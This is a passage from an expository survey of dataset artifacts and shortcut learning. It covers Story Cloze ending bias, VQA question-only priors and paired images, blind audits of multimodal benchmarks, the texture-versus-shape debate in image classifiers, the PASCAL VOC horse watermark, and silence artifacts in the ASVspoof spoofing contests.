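Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, found the same leak independently. Their neural network scored 72.5% from the endings alone and 74.7% with the story. They also estimated that people could choose correctly 78% of the time without the story, partly because some endings are unlikely in any story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues left open whether the winning classifier had learned an artifact of their data or something general about how stories end. Neither is evidence that a system understood the four sentences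 before the ending.

### Story Cloze version 1.5

Mostafazadeh and another organizer, James Allen, helped to rebuild the test. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) first built their own endings-only classifier, which scored 71.5%. Wrong endings contained more negation and mentioned pizza more often, perhaps because workers who needed a wrong object thought of a common one. Right endings were more positive on average. This difference was statistically significant, but such a difference can be nearly useless for predicting individual labels. A classifier that used only sentiment, length and sentence complexity scored 50.3%, while one that used only words and short phrases scored 69.7%.

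Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In the first, workers again wrote both endings, but had to keep them similar in tone and subject and within two words of each other in length. In the second, workers received a complete story and edited its last sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself, stay within three words of the original length, and differ from the original by more than an added "not". These rules helped little at first. The classifier still scored 70.9% on data from the first method and 69.5% on data from the second.

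Three workers then checked each story, and the classifier scored 64.4% on the finished version 1.5, which has 1,571 test cases. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why this check would remove so much of the leak, or say which data they trained the classifier on for each score. If they trained it on the old endings, 64.4% measures only how well the old cues carry over to the new ones.

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) put the repair to a harder test with a later model. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, they built a system on BERT, trained it on the new development set and tested it on version 1.5. The table shows its accuracy in percent, along with Sharma and colleagues' results for their own classifier and for an improved version of cogcomp, the contest's runner-up.

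| System | Input | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier | Endings | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| cogcomp | Story and endings | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| Cui and colleagues' BERT system | Endings | 80.6 | 69.1 |
| Cui and colleagues' BERT system | Story and endings | 90.1 | 82.0 |

The old leader, cogcomp, fell below a classifier that never sees the story, so the endings had probably given it much of its lead. The BERT system's 69.1% also shows that version 1.5 leaks more information about the right answer than the weaker classifier could detect. Still, seeing the story now adds about 13 points to that system's score, up from 9.5.

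Cui and colleagues also removed the story's sentences one at a time. On version 1.5, removing the fourth lowered the score by 7 points, but removing any of the others barely changed it. Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 3.2 points. In one item, a wrestling match "ended in a tie", which rules out the ending in which Janet wins the trophy, whatever happened earlier. Reading the sentence before the ending is a legitimate way to choose, but a system that does little else can score well on a test meant to measure whether it can follow a story.

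The new version was also hard to find. The paper gave a competition page as its location, but a user of that page reported in August 2018 that they saw nothing about it there (rspeer, 2018, *Where is Story Cloze Test 1.5?*).

### One question, two pictures

Visual question answering (VQA) asks a system to answer a free-form question about an image. In *VQA*, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) released the best-known data set, with about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs and ten human answers to each question. Unlike the SNLI paper, *VQA* included a partial-input baseline. The best model scored 57.8% with the image, and a version given only the question scored 50.4%. Always answering "yes" scored 29.7%.

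They also tested people, who scored 83.3% with the image and 40.8% without it. Without the image, the model beat people by almost ten points, most likely because it had learned from the training data which answers go with which questions. For questions beginning "How many", adding the image lowered the accuracy of one of their models from 43.8% to 40.3%.

This happened partly because workers could see the picture when they wrote a question, and people ask whether there is a clock tower mainly when they can see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), by two of the original creators and three others, reports that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. It also reports that "tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many".

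Fixing this requires answers that vary for each question, so that P(answer | question) is spread out and not only P(answer). Even if exactly half of all yes/no answers were "yes", a model could still guess from the opening words, since questions starting "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time and questions starting "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second image for every question. They showed a worker the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. Earlier researchers had done something similar with clipart, where workers could change the scene, but nobody could easily edit photographs that way at the time.

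A program that receives only the question has to give the same answer for both images in a pair. Since the right answers differ, at least one of its answers is wrong, so it can't score above 50% on perfect pairs. This limit applies to every question-only shortcut, including those nobody has noticed.

For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image, often because the object was small or the answer rarely varies. They could not easily find a banana that wasn't yellow, for example. For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. These exceptions raise the highest score a program could get without looking at the images. Out of 100 original questions, 78 have a second image, which makes 178 items. A program that knew the best single answer to every question would get the 22 unpaired items right, along with one item from each of the 78 pairs and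 7 to 9 more from pairs whose answers match. That is about 60% of the total, if every answer counts as either right or wrong.

Real question-only models stay well below that ceiling. Goyal and colleagues measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
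| Baseline with image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| MCB (2016 contest winner) | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

All the models trained on the old data did worse on the new test. With the new training data, MCB recovered most of its loss but the question-only model recovered little, so the gap between them grew from 12.2 to 16.1 points. Some of that growth came from using about twice as much training data, since the gap was 14.6 points with new training data of the original size.

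The old version also hid differences between systems. In the 2016 contest, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues argue that the language cues let very different models reach nearly the same score.

Pairs also allow a stricter measurement. HieCoAtt, trained on the old data, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. When it was trained on the new data, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. So even after the repair, the model missed the difference in about half the pairs, which its accuracy of 54.6% doesn't measure.

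Pairing leaves some cues in place. Questions that begin "What sport" still have a few common answers, so a model that sees only the question can guess the most likely one. A rule that combines the question with some crude feature of the image can also still work, as Feng and colleagues showed for premises and hypotheses. VQA-CP, a later version, instead splits the data so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test set.

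### Training on the test items

Newer models can often answer visual questions without seeing the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. The ratio was above one half for every leading model and benchmark it tested, so adding the images contributed less accuracy than the models already had without them. The models even described images they had never received. But lucky guesses also raise the ratio. On questions with four options, a model that scores 25% by guessing without the images and 45% with them has a ratio of 0.56, even if it uses no shortcut.

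Repeating the blind test helps separate lucky passes from those based on cues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran a blind model three times on 522 visual tasks. The model passed 67 at least once but only four every time. If all 67 had been coin flips, we would expect nine or ten to pass every time, so there is little sign that the model could reliably solve a group of tasks blind. The wording of one question did reveal its answer, by asking what physical process had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing.

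A blind test of this kind measures only what a model has already learned. Brown and colleagues also wanted to measure what a model could learn from the patterns in a benchmark. In CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one. A model would not have learned these patterns beforehand, but it could learn them by training on similar data.

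In their "test-set stress-test", Brown and colleagues split the test questions at random into five groups, called folds, and delete the images or videos. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and right answers in four folds and have it answer the fifth. After five rounds, each question x has a score, s(x), from a model that didn't train on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives the right option, and for numerical ones it measures how close the answer is. The average over all questions estimates how much of the benchmark a model could solve without the images or videos. Subtracting the same model's score before training isolates what it learned from the test set.

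Using the test items themselves helps because most benchmarks of this kind come without training data, and a separate training set could miss quirks that arose when people selected or filtered the test items. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. The table gives the results in percent, with gains computed before rounding. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, chose the right option blind.

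| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, use questions generated from templates. GPT-4o answers more than half of MMMU's college-level questions blind, but training on the other questions doesn't help, so the blind successes probably come from general knowledge. An ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference between MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Qwen2-7B scores about 25% on both before training, but training raises its score more than twice as much on VSI-Bench.

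These figures come from the revised paper. Brown and colleagues' project page lists the first version's much larger gains, 31.4 points on VSI-Bench and 33.3 on CV-Bench. Even in the revision, the CV-Bench gain varies between about 13 and 18 points from run to run, so the method is better for distinguishing large leaks from small ones than for measuring their exact size.

Brown and colleagues also offer a version that shows which cues matter. It replaces the language model with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Someone first has to list possible cues, such as how often each object is the right answer, but the forest then trains in seconds and ranks the cues by importance. On questions about the size of objects, it scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for a baseline based on common answers. The average size of that type of object in the other folds accounted for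 nearly all the importance (0.968 out of 1). Ceiling lights vary widely in size, but dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm and rarely differ by more than a few centimeters, so the model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

Such an audit can itself leak answers. If a cue is looked up using the right answer to the question under test, the forest will find a shortcut that no real model could use. Brown and colleagues exclude such cues and suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold to check that no cue changes. Information can also leak between questions about the same room if they are in different folds. Keeping them in the same fold lowered the forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0% to 38.8%, though the language model's gain barely changed.

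### Pruning by bias score

One possible repair is to delete the questions with the highest scores s(x), run the audit again, and repeat. Each round needs a new audit because deleting questions can create new cues, as it would with "no" in SNLI.

Brown and colleagues built their main example, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with handwritten rules for each type of question instead of this automatic loop. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model they had trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two scores therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

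Removing questions that are easy to answer blind is expected to lower the blind score, so a more informative comparison is with random deletion of the same number of questions. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4, while the automatic loop, working within each question type, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7. A milder automatic version that removed 19.5% of the questions did not change the gap.

The benefit also depended on the model. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which already had a low blind score, it shrank from 9.0 to 8.5. On MMMU, where the audit had found little to remove, deleting 100 questions changed the gap no more than deleting questions at random could.

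### Matched items or deletion

The repairs widened the gap between models given full input and models given partial input by about three points on Story Cloze and four each on VQA and VSI-Bench. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers, so the argument for matched items over deletion depends on other reasons.

Pruning left VSI-Bench with less than half its questions and a different mix of them, since the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore release the pruned version as a separate test, not as a replacement. Goyal and colleagues instead kept the old items and added about 479,000 new ones.

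Deletion also removes only what the detector finds. The language model and the random forest each selected 200 questions to delete from VSI-Bench, but only about 19 were on both lists. Pairing items that have the same question but different answers limits every question-only rule, without anyone having to find the cues first.

That guarantee depends on what the two items in a pair share. In VQA, they share a question but have different images, so a model that sees only the question can't tell which answer is right. In Story Cloze 1.5, they share a story but have different endings, so a model that sees only the endings can still learn to recognize edited sentences. A closer equivalent of the VQA repair would use each ending twice, once after a story that makes it right and once after a story that makes it wrong.

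Such pairs require new material, and workers failed to find a match for more than a fifth of the VQA questions even with 24 photographs to choose from. Maintainers who can't collect more data can still remove examples, compare the result with random deletion, and audit what remains. Brown and colleagues did not audit VSI-Bench-Debiased after pruning, and it still contains shortcuts. Training on similar questions raises LLaVA-Video-7B's score without the video from 20.3% to 32.0%.

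## Setting image cues against each other: texture and shape

Hiding part of an item works when the item has separate parts, such as a question and a picture. An object's shape and texture are harder to separate because both are in the same pixels. Researchers can instead use cue-conflict images, in which the shape belongs to one category and the texture to another. A model's answer then shows which cue it follows.

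The best-known experiment of this kind found that image classifiers mostly follow texture while people follow shape. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The result suggested that a high score on ImageNet did not require recognizing objects the way people do, though researchers still disagree about how much it shows.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

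In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify an image by applying layers of small filters to it. The networks recognized ordinary and gray photographs about as well as people, but did much worse on black silhouettes and outlines. They may need texture, or they may just perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Cue-conflict images help separate these explanations because they look more like photographs.

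The researchers made them with style transfer, which combines two images into a third that has the layout of the first and the fine patterns of the second. The layouts came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. The patterns came from 48 texture images, such as a patch of elephant skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. The researchers made 1,280 combinations from these images.

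In one example, ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for a photograph of a cat. For an image of the same cat with an elephant's skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

Ten people classified the same 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favored neither cue and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

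shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape share (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

This score leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there were many. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often a larger group of CNNs named either cue. When the networks could choose among all their categories, they named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. When they were limited to preselected categories, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. The averages imply that shape made up 16% of the answers matching a cue in the first case and 40% in the second. Texture leads in both cases, but the size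 of its lead depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

### What small patches reveal about ImageNet

A network might learn texture because texture is enough to classify the images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge, who had also worked on the cue-conflict study, tested how well a network could do without access to whole shapes. Their BagNet, a version of ResNet-50, scores every category for each small square patch of an image, then averages the scores, ignoring where each patch was.

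BagNet's top five guesses included the right label for 87.6% of the test images when it used patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image's area. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. So a program can do well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of objects.

Some of the useful patches don't show the object. BagNets often recognize the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch. They recognize book jackets mainly by the lettering, and mistook a miniskirt for one because the picture contained prominent letters.

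Like the hypothesis-only baseline, BagNet shows that the benchmark permits a shortcut, but not whether ordinary networks use it. To test an ordinary network, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method does not work for newer designs such as ResNet, and other tests showed that deeper networks combine information from distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 does.

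The result also doesn't single out texture. A small patch can contain a beak or an eye, which has a shape of its own.

### Training on Stylized ImageNet

If training on ImageNet makes networks use texture, changing the training images should change what they learn. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. In the resulting dataset, Stylized ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so a network couldn't pass the later test merely by adapting to one method.

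ResNet-50's shape share rose from 22% to 81% after training on these images. The BagNet results confirm that small patches are less useful in the new data. The table gives the percentage of images for which the right label was among the network's top five guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
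| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Training on stylized images alone made ResNet-50 less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, down from 76.1%. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly better than the original. This version was also better at locating objects in another data set. Joint training on the two sets made networks more robust to most kinds of image damage, including noise, snow and fog.

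Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The remedy didn't change ImageNet's test photographs, which still contain useful textures, so you can't tell from the usual ImageNet score alone whether a network follows shape or texture.

Relying more on shape is not always an improvement. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one altered to favor shape. The altered network was better at recognizing sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse at telling dog breeds apart (45.0% against 71.5%). A dog's coat helps to distinguish its breed, so a network that uses texture is not necessarily relying on a shortcut.

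### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- The "textures" contain more than texture. They also carry color and pieces of shape, so a boat with the texture of chairs has recognizable parts of chairs in it.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. The texture therefore fills the whole image while the shape takes up only part of it, which favors texture in any network that adds up local evidence.
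- People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them toward shape.

The objection about icons affects only the human score and can't explain why networks classified images by texture. The other two are more serious, because the images may have given texture an unfair advantage.

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed color by converting the image to gray. They tested these changes on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories.

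Twenty people also took part. They saw only one version of each photograph and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. They also had a button for images that weren't clear. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
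| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the images' texture was reduced and 83% when their global shape was disrupted, but only 28% when their local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and CLIP came close to the 76% that humans kept. EfficientNet did no better than the basic ResNet-50, so newer designs don't always help.

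These figures conflict with the original claim less than the paper's title suggests. Geirhos and colleagues had argued that texture matters more to CNNs than *global* shape, and reducing texture did hurt the basic ResNet-50 slightly more than disrupting global shape did. With texture reduced, that network lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. Geirhos and colleagues had also traced the bias to the training data rather than calling it inherent to CNNs.

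More seriously, the two changes used to compare texture and local shape were not equally strong. In the researchers' checks, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the measured shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. A larger loss of accuracy from shuffling could therefore mean that the network relies more on shape, or that shuffling did more damage to the image.

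### Preference and reliance

Cue conflict measures preference, or which cue a network follows when the cues disagree, while suppression measures reliance, or how much accuracy the network loses without a cue.

For example, suppose a network adds up points for each category. A cat's fur gives "cat" three points, a cat's outline gives it two, and no other category gets more than one point from a photograph of a cat. Elephant skin gives "elephant" three points. On a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by three to two, so the network always classifies such images by texture. If we remove the fur from an ordinary photograph, "cat" still wins with two points to at most one. The network loses no accuracy, so its reliance on texture, measured by that loss, is zero.

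Both results can therefore be true of the same network. The example also shows that suppression can mislead when either of two cues is enough on its own, because removing just one has no effect and the network seems to rely on neither. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by suppressing two cues at once. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only color.

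A model's preference between shape and texture matters when users expect the usual link between the two to break, as it does in cartoons or sculptures, while its reliance on each cue matters when they expect blurred or low-quality photographs.

### Further tests in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have not settled how much CNNs rely on texture, largely because the answer depends on the method. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) also tested the cues separately, but their results agreed with the cue-conflict experiment. To make texture images, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled the cells with random pieces of the same picture. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 84.8% of these correctly, compared with 98.9% of the originals. To make shape images, they smoothed away surface detail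 while preserving edges. ResNet-101 classified 32.6% of these correctly.

Their cells are on average about as large as the squares in a 6 × 6 grid, yet shuffling those squares left ResNet-50 with only 28% of its accuracy. The two studies used different networks, pictures and scoring rules, so it is hard to say why their results differ. The teams also describe similar scrambled images in opposite ways, one as keeping texture and the other as losing local shape.

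Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, addressed the unequal strength of the changes. They described each image by a fixed set of simple visual measurements, without using any of the networks under test. From these they computed how well the categories separate, before and after altering the images:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

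damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

The researchers blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, at many strengths. They compared results at similar damage scores, where a score of zero means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as they were in the original images. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

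This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but matching the damage may not be the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves neighboring parts of an object connected. Even at one pair of settings they had not matched for damage, the CNNs kept an average of 68% of their accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Blur also removes some shape. The researchers limit their conclusion to the methods, models and images they tested, and accept that preference for a cue and reliance on it can differ.

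Kim and colleagues instead rebuilt the test images. In their study, 88 people showed low agreement about the textures in the original cue-conflict images (0.29) and higher agreement about the shapes (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also criticized the shape share because it doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%.

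The replacement dataset has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half chosen for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures. Each image shows only one cue, either shape or texture. A network's score on an image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right category, so ranking it second earns 1/2. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

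In the new test, the cues no longer compete within an image, so it measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone. Its figure is therefore not a corrected version of the old one. Kim and colleagues also chose categories and images to make both cues easy for people and models to recognize, which may push the result toward one half. The study gives good reason to distrust the exact size of the original bias, but it doesn't show that networks treat the cues equally when they conflict.

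Researchers agree more widely that training data affects which cue a network follows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added textures to small photographs from ten categories and varied how often the texture matched the label. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of existing networks and tested the classifiers on images with conflicting cues. The classifiers chose the texture's category 5% of the time when the texture had matched the label only at chance level in training, and 86% of the time when it had always matched.

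Further training easily undid this protection. In networks trained from scratch with uninformative textures, one pass through data with highly predictive textures raised the share of texture choices from 7% to 83%. The effect on ImageNet may be weaker, because textures in normal photographs are much less reliable than the added ones. The shape share is still worth measuring again after any further training, including the final round on ordinary photographs that produced the most accurate network trained with Stylized ImageNet.

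### The watermark on the horses

Texture is part of the object, so people can argue about whether using it is a shortcut. A case from PASCAL VOC, an earlier series of object recognition contests, is unambiguous. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a system that used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes local features of an image. On the 2007 contest's images, the two did almost equally well on horses. The network had an average precision (a measure of how well a system ranks pictures with horses above the rest) of 81.6%, and the Fisher vector system had 80.5%.

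The researchers then made heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the system's score for a category and works backward, dividing the score among the pixels so that

score = sum of the relevance of all pixels

The relevant pixels for the deep network were on the horse, while nearly all the relevance for the Fisher vector system was in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. The contest images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that horse pictures there very often carried such a tag.

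Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting it out made the Fisher vector system fail to recognize the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the system's answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag suppresses a cue, while pasting it onto another picture creates a conflict between cues, and here both tests showed that the system relied on the tag. Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's decision.

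Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps automatically so that no one had to inspect each one by hand. The Fisher vector system used four main strategies to recognize horses, two of which relied on the tag. The grouping also exposed a flaw the researchers had missed in the deep network, which identified some airplanes by the plain blue borders they had added to make the pictures square.

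### What the organizers changed

Outsiders found both problems after the contests had ended. The last PASCAL VOC contest was in 2012, three years before the first report of the tag, and the last ImageNet contest was a year before the cue-conflict study. Neither group of organizers had a later contest in which to fix its test, and there is no sign that either changed its images in response.

After the horse watermark was discovered, three studies that used PASCAL VOC images found new models relying on it: *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). The first of these models was a deep network, so the earlier deep network's success did not mean that others would ignore the watermark. ImageNet's standard test photographs also stayed in use, including in experiments by Burgert and colleagues and by Jiang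 and colleagues.

The tag would have been much easier to fix than texture. Bach and colleagues suggested using heatmaps during data collection to find artifacts, then adding images that make those artifacts useless for classification. For PASCAL VOC, that could mean placing the same tag on pictures from every category, though cropping it out could also work. Removing texture from ImageNet would also remove information that people use to recognize animals and materials.

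## One challenge series over a decade: silence in spoofed speech

ASVspoof, a series of contests on detecting fake speech, has had five editions since 2015, and in the data of every edition silence helped reveal whether a recording was fake. Its organizers could address the flaw in later editions, whereas those of PASCAL VOC had no later contest in which to remove the horse watermark. Two ASVspoof organizers, Tomi Kinnunen and Nicholas Evans, co-wrote papers presenting all five editions, so the series shows how much the same people learned from one kind of recurring flaw.

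"ASV" stands for automatic speaker verification, software that checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. An attacker can try to fool it in three main ways. Text-to-speech software reads text in the target's voice, voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like the target, and a replay attack plays a recording of the target through a loudspeaker. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) reports that the attacks in the first edition raised a verification system's EER from about 2% to 36% for male voices and 40% for female ones. Contestants build detectors that separate bona fide recordings from spoofed ones before a verification system accepts them.

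| Edition | Spoofed speech | Source of bona fide speech | How silence differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted | Studio recordings | Less of it in some synthetic speech |
| 2017 | Replayed | Phone recordings by volunteers | Exact zeros only in bona fide speech |
| 2019 | Synthetic, converted and replayed (simulated) | Studio recordings | Longer at the end of replays, shorter at both ends of synthetic speech |
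| 2021 | Synthetic, converted and replayed (real rooms) | Studio recordings and two other collections | As in 2019 for synthetic speech |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Synthetic, converted and altered to fool detectors | Recordings from many devices | Uneven in the training data, trimmed from the test data |

*The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured what share of each recording in the 2015 data was silent, and found a lower share in three of the text-to-speech attacks than in human speech.

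### Zeros that only bona fide recordings kept

The 2017 edition covered replay attacks and drew 49 systems, according to *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018). Its bona fide speech came from RedDots, a collection volunteers recorded on Android phones. To make the spoofed speech, the organizers and other contributors played these recordings through devices ranging from laptop speakers to studio monitors and re-recorded them in places ranging from a balcony to an echo-free room.

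A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, and some of the RedDots recordings contained stretches in which every sample was exactly zero. A loudspeaker, a room and a second microphone all add a little noise, so the replayed copies had small non-zero values in the same places. A program could therefore label any recording with a run of zeros as bona fide. The zeros had done little harm when researchers used RedDots to tell speakers apart, but they became an artifact when the organizers reused the recordings to test replay detection.

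In *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues describe the corrected version of the data that the organizers released in February 2018. They thank Ricardo Violato, Pavel Korshunov, Bhusan Chettri and their colleagues for pointing out the problem after the contest. Few recordings had the flaw, but they warn that it could still affect results, especially for detectors that learn to focus on particular moments in a recording. The organizers also published the test labels and the details of every replay setup, which they had withheld during the contest, so outsiders could now study which replays a detector caught and why.

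The 2017 data still had problems after the correction. More than two years later, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, counted over 60 papers that had used the data set and found that none had examined why detectors seemed to work on it. They described several artifacts and showed how detectors could exploit them. Correcting the zeros had removed one cue that distinguished bona fide from replayed recordings, but detectors could still use the audio before and after the speech. Chettri and colleagues recommended discarding that audio in both training and testing, and marked where the speech starts and ends so that others could remove it.

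### Entropy as a check on the data

Three people from the team behind version 2.0 also helped to develop a general check for speech data sets. Lapidot, Delgado and colleagues, in *Speech database and protocol validation using waveform entropy*, count how often each possible sample value occurs in a recording. With 16 bits per sample there are 65,536 possible values. If P(k) is the share of samples with value k, the entropy of recording s is

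H(s) = − Σ P(k) log2 P(k)

where the sum covers every value that occurs. Entropy is low when a few values dominate and high when the samples spread evenly over many values. For example, a recording that uses 1,024 values equally often has an entropy of 10 bits. If zeros replaced half of its samples, the entropy would fall to about 6 bits, but if they replaced only a tenth, it would still be about 9.5. A small number of zeros, like those in the first version of the 2017 data, would be easy to miss.

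The check then compares the spread of entropies in the training, development and test sets. On TIMIT, a collection recorded in one booth with one type of headset, the sets matched closely. On ASVspoof 2015, the bona fide recordings matched across the three sets. The spoofed recordings differed, as expected, because the organizers had put new attacks in the test set.

In version 2.0 of the 2017 data, the bona fide recordings also differed across the three sets, although the definition of bona fide speech was the same in all of them. Lapidot and colleagues concluded that the sets were not well balanced. They suggest that the variety of phones and rooms, or some other factor the organizers had failed to balance, may explain the differences.

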